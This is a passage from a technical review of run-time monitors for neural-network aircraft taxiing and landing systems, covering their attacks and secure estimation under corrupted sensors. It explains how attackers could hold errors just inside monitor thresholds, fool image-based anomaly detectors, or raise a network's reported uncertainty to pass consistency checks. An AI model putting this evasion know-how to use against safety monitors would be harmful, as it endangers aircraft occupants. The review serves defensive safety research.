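*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how Boeing's TaxiNet works. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, the network estimates cross-track error (the distance to the left or right of the centreline) and heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline). A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The images came from X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator.

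*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a comparable network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. A monitor can estimate the cross-track error by other means and compare the two estimates, so it doesn't have to trace the network's calculation.

### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

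Cofer and his team at Collins Aerospace built their 2020 demonstration on the first edition of F3269. The network steers the aircraft, three conventional monitors estimate the cross-track error, and a program called the contingency manager sets the speed to normal, slow or halt.

The preferred monitor uses satellite navigation. It adds up the aircraft's measured velocity to estimate how far it has moved sideways, so small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.1 m/s becomes 3 metres after 30 seconds. The computer vision monitor finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when satellite navigation is unavailable or has become less accurate than the camera, and its estimate also resets the satellite monitor's position. If neither is available, the system relies on an inertial monitor, which starts from the best earlier estimate and adds up the measured acceleration.

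A monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence, rather than taking a vote among the three. Cofer presents the variety of monitors as a way to maximise availability, so that the aircraft can keep taxiing when one of them drops out. The three estimates are not fully independent, because the vision monitor can reset the satellite monitor and supply the inertial monitor's starting point. If a misleading line on the pavement caused an error in the vision monitor's estimate, the error could spread to the other two.

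The contingency manager checks where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. If either position is too far from the centreline, the manager slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. In the earlier taxi example, slowing from 5 to 3 m/s would move the trigger threshold from 5.3 to about 7.5 metres from the centreline, so an aircraft 6 metres out could continue slowly instead of blocking the runway.

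The team created a fault by training a network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon. Cofer shows this run without the monitors, to demonstrate the unsafe behaviour, and again with them, when they intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team also trained a network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer shows that run only with the monitors, which slowed or stopped the aircraft according to its predicted cross-track error. Readers cannot tell from his account what the afternoon network would have done without the monitors, or whether every intervention was necessary.

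The demonstration appears to have run in simulation, since Cofer reports no trial on a real aircraft. It shows that the architecture can work in lighting unfamiliar to the network. But one of its two safety requirements was to avoid unnecessary stops, and Cofer does not report how often they occurred.

### Contracts and the assurance argument

The Collins team also wanted evidence that the architecture would work beyond the runs it had recorded. According to Cofer, the team described the system's parts and connections in AADL, a language for modelling architectures, and checked the model with a tool called AGREE.

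In AGREE, each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The tool checks that the contracts together imply the property required of the whole system. As an invented example, suppose the monitor guarantees a position estimate within 1 metre of the true position. The contingency manager assumes this accuracy and guarantees to command a halt while there is still room to stop, and the brakes guarantee a minimum deceleration. Together, these contracts imply that the aircraft stays on the pavement. If an attacker makes the monitor's estimate wrong by 3 metres, the monitor no longer meets its contract, so the analysis no longer shows that the aircraft will stay on the pavement.

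The team generated the monitor selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct. It used another tool, Resolute, to assemble the safety case, which relied on the variety of monitors, the proofs for the generated programs and contingency actions that minimise stopping when a monitor is available.

### NASA's centreline tracking work

NASA researchers studied a similar taxiing system in X-Plane and put more effort into finding where its network failed. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combines two tools. SYSAI runs the simulator before deployment to build a statistical model of when the system is safe, and R2U2 uses the results to monitor the system at run time.

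Each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions is impractical. SYSAI uses the results of some initial runs to predict the largest cross-track error for other starting positions and headings, then selects the next run likely to be most informative. It can concentrate on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where an extra run reveals more than one in conditions that are clearly safe.

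Almost no runs succeeded when the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet of the centreline. About half succeeded with a limit of 40 feet, and all did with 50. The aircraft did better when it started to the left of the centreline than to the right. Forty feet is about 12 metres, or eight times the distance in Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet. However, SYSAI varied the starting position and heading, so these runs were harder than ordinary taxiing.

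Time of day mattered even more. The developers had trained the network on images from nine in the morning. Earlier images were darker, which reduced the network's performance, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. He and Schumann's 2024 extension of the work, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, reports that the system effectively stopped working when the shadow appeared. Their monitor therefore permits operation only between 9:00 and 14:30, although they say performance drops after 14:00.

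R2U2 checks such rules during operation. Its rules can also limit how long a condition may last, using temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time. One rule in the 2022 paper raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than ten seconds. Tolerating brief deviations prevents many false alarms, but it lets the aircraft move further across the runway before an alarm is raised. At 5 m/s, the speed limit in another of the paper's rules, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline moves almost 9 metres sideways in ten seconds.

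Other rules flag an output that freezes or jumps about. He and Schumann's rules for the edge of the runway take the cross-track and heading errors from the network itself, so they won't trigger if the aircraft drifts towards the edge while the network's output places it on the centreline. The navigation system supplies the starting position and the speed along the runway, but their rules don't use it to keep checking the sideways position. Cofer's monitors do, so they could catch a smooth, plausible error that these rules would miss.

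In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu (2024) replaces a network with a simplified model, sometimes a worst-case one, and uses a verification tool to work out how the network's outputs must behave for the whole system to be safe. A run-time monitor then checks the outputs against those conditions. Rules derived this way have a firmer basis than thresholds fitted to simulated runs.

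### Dirt on the camera lens

He and colleagues also examined camera failures, including dirt or an insect on the lens. They represented the dirt as a black square and moved it around the image. It made little difference in many places, but was most harmful near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, where they suspect the network looks for the centreline or other markings.

A monitor that shut down the network for every speck of dirt would cause many false alarms. Theirs works in several steps:

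1. A conventional program finds the blocked parts of the image.
2. The monitor compares them with SYSAI's map of the sensitive areas and calculates a risk value.
3. Temporal rules filter out brief obstructions and situations such as darkness, which could look like a blocked lens.
4. The monitor combines the result with its other checks and tells the switch whether to keep using the network.

The 2024 version adds a second network. The first performs better overall but is more sensitive to dirt in certain places, so the system switches to the second when dirt appears there. If neither network meets the requirements, the system uses an assured fallback. He and Schumann argue that R2U2 assures that the newly chosen network will perform safely. They base this on a statistical analysis of past runs, which is weaker evidence than the proof that Simplex normally requires for a fallback.

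The researchers also examined foggy lenses and images that were too dark or too bright. The results show which faults harm the networks and how engineers could write rules for them, but neither paper reports how many of these faults the R2U2 monitor detected or how often it raised a false alarm.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, also stress-test a controller before deployment and add a run-time monitor. They focus on failures of the whole system because many wrong estimates are harmless. He and Schumann likewise found that both of their networks made noticeable errors, but steering remained satisfactory because the controller was robust.

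### A guarantee for the monitor's mistakes

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), at Stanford, went further in connecting the monitor to a guarantee. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, they simulated 20 taxi runs in X-Plane with a network trained on clear mornings. The network's estimates were good enough for 20 seconds, while the weather was clear. Then it began to rain, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

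Their method uses an anomaly score, a number that rises as an image looks less familiar. When the score crosses a threshold, the aircraft switches to a fallback that doesn't use the network. Until then, the controller allows for a limited error in the network's estimates and only takes actions that leave the fallback feasible. (MPC stands for model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead.) The guarantee has the form

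P(the aircraft stays within its limits throughout the run) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk that the designer accepts.

Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which compares a new case with earlier ones. In a simplified example, engineers record the anomaly score at the moment the network fails in each of 19 runs. If the next failure arises in the same way, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest score of the 20. A monitor that triggers at the lowest recorded score should therefore miss at most 5% of such failures. The real method is more complicated because successive images in a run are similar.

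This works for any network, even with a poor anomaly score, although a poor score will trigger the fallback more often. The designer must choose how much error to tolerate. A higher tolerance makes the aircraft drive more cautiously all the time, while a lower one makes it switch to the fallback sooner. Sinha and colleagues report that their system remained safe with a low rate of false positives in unfamiliar conditions, and that calibrating the monitor took far fewer images than training the network.

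The guarantee wouldn't hold under a deliberate attack. An attacker would look for a failure with an unusually low score, so the next failure wouldn't arise in the same way as the 19 in the example. Sinha and colleagues also assume that the measurements the fallback uses always remain accurate.

### Learned functions on real aircraft

Cofer's team planned to move from taxiing to collision avoidance, again with a monitor and a conventional alternative to the network. Boeing demonstrated a collision avoidance network on a real aeroplane in 2021, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary built the system for a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, and describe it in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023).

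The network learned by trial and error over about a million simulated encounters with another aircraft. The simulated aeroplane could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second, so that the real Cessna, which could manage 5, would be able to follow the routes. In an encounter, the system produces a route of 20 waypoints in less than 60 milliseconds and sends it to the existing autopilot. The design allows an external monitor to track how far the aircraft departs from the route, and to request a new route or switch to a backup mode.

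In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues still conclude that the network should not operate without a safety layer. They leave the flight data to a separate paper and do not report how often the monitor intervened in flight.

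This network gets the positions of both aircraft from satellite navigation and radio broadcasts, not from a camera. Its designers assume that those positions are correct and that the other aircraft holds its course. A monitor that only checks whether the Cessna is following its planned route would not detect a false position for the other aircraft.

Other flights have tested different parts of the problem:

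- Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests of small drones in which the safety functions run independently of an unassured autopilot. The system assesses risk during the flight and can carry out a contingency action automatically or through the pilot.
- *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft to test neural network controllers with run-time assurance.
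- *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) did use cameras. Its team tested vision-based collision avoidance in a simulator with realistic images, then for about 80 hours in flight at two outdoor sites, and observed similar performance in both.
- Machine learning also flew the X-62A, the F-16 from the VISTA tests, in practice dogfights. Safety pilots could disengage it but never had to, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

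The ViSafe flights are valuable because simulated images may leave out things that cause a network to make errors in real light. But the flights are too short to establish a low failure rate. Even if a system flew 80 hours without a failure, the usual statistical bound would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less often than about once every 27 hours.

### Needless stops and attackers

The table compares the tests of monitored taxiing with Boeing's collision avoidance work.

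| Work | Where it ran | Faults or conditions tried | Rate of needless interventions | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cofer, taxiing | Apparently simulation | Networks trained at the wrong time of day | Not given | No |
| He and colleagues, and He and Schumann, taxiing | Simulation | Time of day, dirt on the lens, fogged lens, images too dark or too bright | Not given | No |
| Sinha and colleagues, taxiing | Simulation | Changes in the weather | Described as low | No |
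| Osipychev and colleagues, collision avoidance | Simulation and a real aeroplane | Random encounters in simulation | Not given | No |

None of the tests in the table included an adaptive attacker, who knows how the monitor works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds. The pilot in the VISTA flights came closest, but he could attack only through the controls. Aircraft companies don't have to publish their own flight tests, so some may have tried more than this.

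Engineers could measure the rate of needless stops fairly easily in a simulator. If an aircraft completed 3,000 representative taxi runs without one, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in a thousand runs. At three minutes per run, that would take 150 hours on one computer. The result would apply to the conditions in those runs, and engineers could not use it to predict how often somebody could cause a stop on purpose.

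Testing against an attacker requires searching for failures. SYSAI does part of this by using earlier results to choose the next test near the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. He and colleagues used it to find positions of dirt that made the network fail, then designed the monitor around those findings. They don't report repeating the search with the monitor on. Doing so could have revealed obstructions that mislead the network without triggering the monitor, and harmless ones that cause the monitor to stop the aircraft.

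## Can an attacker mislead the network without tripping the monitor?

Researchers have attacked aircraft vision networks mostly in simulation and usually without the kind of monitor that F3269 requires. Their results show how far an attacker can move the network's estimate, and the monitor's design determines how much of that error goes undetected. This section assumes that the attacker can influence only the vision network's input and that any independent measurements the monitor uses, such as a satellite position, are accurate.

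### Attacks on taxiing and landing networks

The clearest result comes from *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), which simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s in X-Plane. A network estimated the aircraft's position from images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple controller steered. Earlier analyses had found that this combination keeps the aircraft on the runway from most starting positions. But when Rober and colleagues altered each image by at most 0.021 per pixel (about 2% of the full range, assuming the usual scale of 0 to 1), the aircraft crossed the edge of the runway, 10 metres from the centreline.

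This attack was digital, meaning it changed the image's pixel values after the camera had recorded it. It was also white-box, meaning the attacker knew the network's structure and parameters. Someone standing beside a runway has no access to the image data and may not have a copy of the network.

Random errors do less damage. *SAVER* (2024) describes a test with random noise in every pixel of TaxiNet's input images. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and had to get within 1 metre of it in 100 metres of runway. With the noise, its likelihood of succeeding was below 90%. The two tests used different noise and starting positions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but poor centring is a much milder failure than leaving the runway.

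An attacker may not need unusually large errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) examines a taxiing controller under the worst perception errors within a given range. When the range covered 99.7% of errors, the original controller was unsafe, although it was safe with other settings. Ordinary errors of this size partly cancel out over time, but an attacker can try to keep them all in the same direction.

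For landing, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, tested seven published methods of altering images digitally. Their own network's average error across six quantities, including the distance along the flight path and the aircraft's pitch and roll, rose under attack from 19.5% to 21.4% on synthetic images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on photographs from real landings. They report that the other networks they tried got significantly worse under attack. They had trained their own network on images altered by the same methods they used in the test, so its good result may not carry over to a new method.

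*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* reports much larger errors from changes that could happen in flight. The researchers rotated runway images, as if the aircraft had banked, and changed their contrast. On unaltered images, the median position error was about 200 metres. They then searched for the worst combination of up to 10 degrees of roll and a moderate change in contrast. Within two seconds of searching per image, the median error passed 1,000 metres. Less than 2,600 metres from the runway, a roll of about 15 degrees made the network fail on 90% of images, compared with about 30 degrees further out.

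These figures overstate the danger of an undetected error. The researchers counted a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres, but a network that finds no runway gives the aircraft no position to follow, and any monitor would detect that. An attacker on the ground also can't make the aircraft bank. Finally, the researchers judged each image separately, so a check for sudden jumps might have caught many of the other failures.

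Formal verification can prove in advance that some image changes will not mislead the network. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes such checks on a prototype Airbus network for three common kinds of image change. It leaves simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast, larger networks, and sharper images to future work.

These studies all altered images on a computer rather than placing a pattern or a light in front of an aircraft's camera, so the evidence on physical attacks comes from cars and from cameras pointed down at vehicles.

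### Errors that stay inside the threshold

An independent position monitor should have caught the attack in *GUARDIAN*. In the earlier taxi example, the monitor triggered braking at 5.3 metres for an aircraft moving at the same speed and pointing 20 degrees off the centreline. To go unnoticed, an attacker has to keep the aircraft inside the trigger threshold. If the designer chose the bounds and threshold well, the aircraft is safe there by definition, whatever caused the error.

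A small constant error can hold the aircraft off to one side. The controller in *GUARDIAN* commands a steering angle of

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. If an attacker adds 3 metres to every estimate of p, the aircraft settles 3 metres to the other side and rolls parallel to the centreline. Adding 5 degrees to every estimate of θ has almost the same effect, since 0.44 × 5 / 0.74 is about 3. The aircraft is then twice as far out as Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet allowed, but a monitor that only protects the edge of the pavement has no reason to act.

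This does no harm on an empty runway, but if another aircraft is parked beside a taxiway, a wingtip could hit it while the wheels are still well within the bounds. In that case, the designer mistakenly set a limit based on the pavement without accounting for the wings. An attacker makes such mistakes more dangerous by keeping the aircraft in a position it would otherwise seldom reach.

A steady error also moves an aircraft much further than random errors of the same size. Suppose a landing network's sideways errors have a standard deviation of 4 metres and vary independently from image to image. If the camera takes ten images per second and the autopilot in effect averages over two seconds, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 4/√20, or 0.9 metres, whereas a constant error of 4 metres is not reduced at all. Natural errors can be steady too, for example when a shadow lies along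 one side of the runway, but an attacker will aim for a steady error.

A steady error is most dangerous at touchdown, because the limits are tight and it eventually becomes too late to go around. In an invented example, the runway is 30 metres wide and the aircraft's outer wheels are 5 metres from its middle, so the middle must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. In the last few seconds, no recovery function works, and gusts and the final flare shift the aircraft sideways by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The table gives the chance of a wheel leaving the runway, depending on how far off-centre the aircraft is when the last recovery function stops working.

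| Distance from the centreline | Chance of leaving the runway |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 2 m | 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 m | 1 in 4,300 |
| 4 m | 1 in 740 |

A designer might set the trigger threshold at 4 metres. If ordinary approaches get that far out only once in a thousand landings, they add about one accident in 740,000 landings. The designer might accept that for a small drone, but the risk is this low only because aircraft seldom come close to the threshold. An attacker who holds every approach just inside 4 metres causes about one accident in 740 landings without triggering the monitor.

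To protect against an error chosen by an attacker, the designer has to ensure that even the largest error below the threshold is safe. For a risk of about one in a million, the threshold in this example would have to be half a metre from the centreline. A monitor whose position can be 2 metres wrong can't enforce that, and such a tight threshold would cause go-arounds on many good approaches. The designer would need a wider runway, a more accurate monitor or a recovery function that works later in the landing. The claim that errors below the threshold are harmless therefore holds more easily for taxiing on open pavement than for the last seconds of a landing.

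### Evidence from drones

Researchers have shown on drones that small errors can add up without raising an alarm. They tested this weakness by falsifying sensor data rather than camera images.

A drone's software usually predicts what its sensors should measure next, then compares the prediction with the actual measurement. It raises an alarm if the difference is much larger than normal. Otherwise, it accepts the measurement and bases its next prediction on it. An attacker can therefore add a small error at each step, and the errors accumulate.

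Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, trained one neural network to imitate a drone's position estimator from its inputs and outputs, and another to produce false measurements that would divert the drone without triggering its anomaly detector. In tests on simulated and real drones, the attack caused deviations of tens of metres while the drones' own estimates appeared normal. A stronger detector called SAVIOR didn't stop the attack, but it limited the deviation to at most 2.5 metres.

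In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), Erba, Castellanos and colleagues changed the settings of a drone's motion sensor so that fresh data stopped arriving. The drone crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from its route, and the anomaly detectors they tested missed the attack. ArduPilot, a common autopilot, raises an alarm only if the mismatch between prediction and measurement stays too large for more than a second.

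Both attacks need access that a person with a painted pattern doesn't have. Kim's group assumed that the attacker could read and change messages inside the drone's software, and Erba's group needed to insert a message on the wires between its components. Their results are still relevant to vision monitors that only check for sudden changes. Such a monitor rejects a runway position that jumps 300 metres between images, but could accept one that moves a metre at a time. A monitor that compares the vision estimate with an accurate satellite position limits the total drift, because the satellite position doesn't move with the estimate.

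### Monitors that examine the image or the network

Without a second position estimate for comparison, the monitor can only check the image, the network's internal values or the runway points the network outputs. Designers usually tune such monitors on fog, blur and noise, and good results in those conditions are not evidence that a monitor will detect an attack by someone who knows how it works.

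The out-of-distribution monitor that Dario and colleagues tested checks only four measured properties of an image. A LARD image has more than six million pixels, so a great many different images share the same four values. An attacker can search these for one that misleads the network. Frosted-glass blur had already got past the monitor in this way, though it was not designed to.

Dario and colleagues' out-of-model-scope monitor is harder to evade, because a misleading image has to make the network output a wrong position while producing internal values the monitor accepts. But an attacker with a copy of both the network and the monitor can search for such an image. Only an adaptive attack could test whether one exists, and the researchers didn't run that test.

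In image classification, defences have done badly against adaptive attacks, which are designed around the specific defence being tested. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used such attacks to defeat ten published detectors of altered images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen later defences, even though their designers had often tried adaptive attacks themselves. These were digital attacks on general image networks, so they don't prove that a runway monitor would fail, but they make it unwise to rely on a learned monitor that only its designers have tried to beat.

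The test results also depend on how well the tester searches for failures. *Robust Validation* compares three ways of finding the worst roll and contrast. A standard attack method, which repeatedly follows the direction in which the error grows fastest, got stuck and did no better than random guessing, and it did worse when it had both roll and contrast to adjust. A method that systematically divides up the full range of roll and contrast values found failures that the other two missed. Testing with only the standard method would have made the network look much more robust than it was.

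The check against the runway's known shape is harder for an attacker to evade. Valentin and colleagues tested it with an artificial fault that made the far end of the runway appear 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near end and the misplaced far end, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones. The researchers also note that the check weakens as the errors in the different corners become more correlated.

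An attacker would therefore have to move all four corners together, so that they form a correct picture of the runway as seen from a different position. Ordinary faults may rarely do this. It is unknown how hard it is to do on purpose, because Valentin and colleagues constructed the faults they tested and did not try to produce them by altering an image.

The check is also vulnerable because it relies on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty about each corner. It divides the misfit by this uncertainty and squares the result. With four corners, a threshold of 9.2 would give a false alarm on about 1% of normal images. In an invented example, a misfit scores 16 when the network outputs an uncertainty of one pixel, so the check rejects it. If the attacker's pattern also raises that uncertainty to two pixels, the same misfit scores 4 and passes. The protection level that Bruvik and colleagues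 calculate would limit this attack, since it rises with the network's uncertainty until the system is declared unavailable.

Rober and colleagues instead offer a guarantee designed for attacks. Their filter assumes that the attacker can change each pixel by no more than a known amount, ε. For each image, a verification tool calculates every position the network could have reported for any image within ε of it. The filter adds an allowance for the network's ordinary error, then lets the steering command through only if it is safe for all the resulting positions. Otherwise, it chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

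In the taxi simulation, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway under the attack that had previously pushed it off. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for a controller that acted ten times per second. At one point, the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, but a full right turn moved all of them in a safe direction. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the images, and all stayed on the runway.

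The guarantee covers pixel changes only up to ε. A physical pattern may turn a few pixels from black to white, which is the largest change possible. To cover that, the designer would have to set ε to the full range of pixel values, and the filter could then barely narrow down the aircraft's position. The proof also requires the range of possible positions to be reasonably small, which the system has to check during operation. The demonstration used images of only 128 pixels, far too few to find a distant runway.

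### Why a physical attack is harder

Defenders can fairly reply that changing pixels on a computer is much easier than changing the scene in front of a moving aircraft. A physical pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and the camera may not resolve it at all.

The viewing geometry on approach makes it harder to attack with a printed pattern on the ground. If a 45-metre-wide runway appears ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, each pixel covers 4.5 metres across the runway and, because the camera sees the ground at an angle of only about 3 degrees, about 86 metres along it. A printed sheet the size of a car would fill only a small part of one pixel, so its pattern would not show. At a tenth of the distance, a pixel covers 0.45 by 8.6 metres, so the pattern becomes visible but looks completely different. A bright light could affect a pixel without filling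 it, but people would notice it more easily.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals to hide vehicles from overhead cameras. They used only colours that their printer could produce, made each decal fit on the vehicle's roof, and kept the detail coarse enough to see from the air. In simulation, the decals had little effect on networks that draw boxes around objects. Their success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points above that of a control decal of the same size, and much of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof. Networks that label each pixel were more vulnerable.

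Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect with real printed decals, but their test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate from the simulation. It showed only that the true rate was below 13.3%. They also describe mixed results from other groups. Hartnett's group found attacks on overhead detectors much harder in practice than earlier work suggested, and Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. But Du's group reported that the attack still worked with patches installed on and around real cars.

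Attackers can overcome the problem of distance by moving the pattern along with the target. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack meant to divert a self-driving car onto a different route, in which another vehicle carries the pattern and keeps it in the car's view. The pattern caused a clear and sustained steering deviation in each phase of the attack. Taxiing is the closest aviation equivalent, because aircraft roll slowly and often follow other vehicles. An aircraft on approach has nothing travelling just ahead of it, and its view of the runway changes quickly.

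The defenders also reply that an attacker has to avoid tripping several monitors at once. This argument is strong when the monitors use different evidence. A pattern on the ground can't change a position obtained from satellite navigation, so checking the network's output against that position limits the attacker to errors within the check's tolerance. The argument is weaker when the monitors all examine the same camera image, because one pattern could get past all of them, even if it takes more effort to find.

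An attacker may not have to defeat every monitor, either. In Dario's experiment, about half of the network's ordinary errors passed all three monitors. An attacker who could cause one of those errors would still have to sustain it over a series of images, in a direction that matters. This would be easiest when the network is replacing lost satellite navigation, because nearly every remaining check then depends on the camera.

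## Can the monitor stay safe when its own measurements are attacked?

An attacker who forges a satellite signal, or marks the ground in view of the monitor's own camera, corrupts the evidence that the monitor uses to judge the vision network. Safety analyses of run-time assurance usually leave this case out. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) gives a single method for analysing at least ten resilient architectures, including Simplex. It assumes that an attacker can take over the control software and send any command to the actuators, but cannot spoof or jam the sensors.

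### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Engineers can deal with a monitor that makes mistakes at random, provided they know how often it makes them. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) credits Kaczmarek (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) with the strongest guarantee for such a monitor. Kaczmarek derives an upper limit on the risk of failure over a given period from measurements of how often the monitor misses a danger, how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes to respond.

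A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how such a limit works. Suppose a taxiing network drifts dangerously on one run in 1,000. The monitor misses one in 1,000 of these drifts and detects another one in 1,000 too late for braking to help. The aircraft then leaves the pavement on about two runs in a million, or a risk of about 2% over 10,000 runs. As explained earlier, multiplying these rates no longer works once an attacker chooses the error.

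The guarantee that Sinha and colleagues derived for their taxiing monitor shows where the mathematics stops helping. Their limit on the chance of missing a failure has the form

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV,

where δ is the risk the designer accepts and N is the number of recorded failures used to set the threshold. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the failures in operation differ from failures drawn in the same way as the recorded ones. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. With 99 recorded failures and a δ of 5%, the limit is 6% when TV is 0. An attacker who causes a kind of failure that never appears in the records can raise TV to 1. The limit is then 106%, which is true of any monitor, including one that is switched off.

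Security researchers therefore replaced the rate with a count of corrupted sensors. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) lets those sensors report any values and limits only how many the attacker controls. A designer still has to choose that limit, but it depends on what equipment and access an attack would take, which engineers can study.

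### Two sensors that disagree

The simplest example is a taxiing aircraft with two position sensors, one of which an attacker may control. One sensor reads 0 metres from the centreline and the other reads 8 metres. The trigger threshold is 5.3 metres, as in the earlier taxi example. Either the aircraft is on the centreline and the attacker has falsified the second reading, or it is 8 metres off the centreline and the attacker has falsified the first.

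The monitor receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it has to make the same decision. Letting the aircraft continue may leave the network in control when the aircraft is already past its trigger, while braking may stop an aircraft that is exactly where it should be.

Better software can't solve this, because even a neural network trained on a million past attacks would still receive only the readings 0 and 8. Past readings would help if the false sensor's reading had jumped suddenly, but an attacker can change it gradually, no faster than the aircraft could really drift, so that the false history looks as plausible as the true one.

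A third sensor resolves the disagreement if the attacker still controls only one. Suppose it reads 8. The attacker can't have falsified both of the readings that agree, so the aircraft is 8 metres out. Real sensors never agree exactly, but the monitor can use the middle of the three readings, which lies between the two uncompromised readings or equals one of them. If uncompromised sensors are wrong by at most 1 metre, so is the middle reading, whatever the attacker does.

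If an attacker may control q sensors that all measure the same quantity, the monitor needs 2q + 1 of them. With only 2q, half could read 0 and half 8, and the monitor could not tell which half was right. One more sensor gives the uncorrupted sensors a majority, so the monitor needs five sensors to tolerate two corrupt ones and seven to tolerate three. Error-correcting codes follow the same arithmetic. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can correct one wrong copy. Shoukry and Tabuada's *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) states that, for linear systems in general, nobody can correctly reconstruct the state once an attacker controls half of the sensors or more.

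These counts apply only to sensors that an attacker would have to corrupt separately. Five satellite receivers that accept the same forged signal count as one. Cofer's three taxiing monitors don't count as three either, because an error in the vision monitor can spread to the other two. His system also uses the estimate with the highest confidence instead of the middle one, and a deceived monitor may report very high confidence.

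### When sensors measure different things

Aircraft sensors mostly measure different quantities, but a monitor can combine their measurements because physics connects position, speed and acceleration. Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its whole state from a history of its measurements. A position sensor alone makes a simple system observable, since they can calculate speed from the change in position over time.

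Fawzi and colleagues describe the system by

x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t),

where x is the state, y the list of sensor readings and e the attacker's changes. The matrix A describes how the state evolves and C describes what the sensors measure. The values of e are zero for honest sensors and can be anything for corrupt ones.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that a program can recover the aircraft's true state despite q corrupt sensors if, and only if, any two possible states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation period. If two states would give different readings on only 2q sensors, the attacker can falsify half of those sensors, and the monitor can't tell which half is correct.

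The taxi example shows why counting sensors isn't enough. Suppose the state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and a steady sideways speed. Two aircraft moving in parallel, 8 metres apart, have the same speed, so only the position sensors give different readings for them.

| Sensors on the aircraft | Sensors that reveal a constant offset | Corrupt sensors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 position | 3 | 1 |
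| 2 position, 5 speed | 2 | 0 |
| 3 position, 5 speed | 3 | 1 |
| 5 position | 5 | 2 |

An aircraft with two position sensors and five speed sensors can't tolerate even one corrupt sensor, whereas an aircraft with seven position sensors could tolerate three. Speed sensors can't replace position sensors because they measure how the aircraft moves and not where it started, and inertial sensors have the same weakness. Fawzi and colleagues mention that prior knowledge of the initial state would rule out some possibilities, though they don't pursue this. An aircraft that knew its position before the attack began has this knowledge until its inertial errors grow too large.

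Sparse observability expresses the same test in terms of removing sensors. A system is k-sparse observable if removing any k sensors still leaves enough measurements to determine its state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) cites the general result that, without noise, the state can be recovered exactly despite q corrupt sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. A system with two position sensors and five speed sensors fails this test for q = 1, because removing both position sensors leaves no way to determine the offset.

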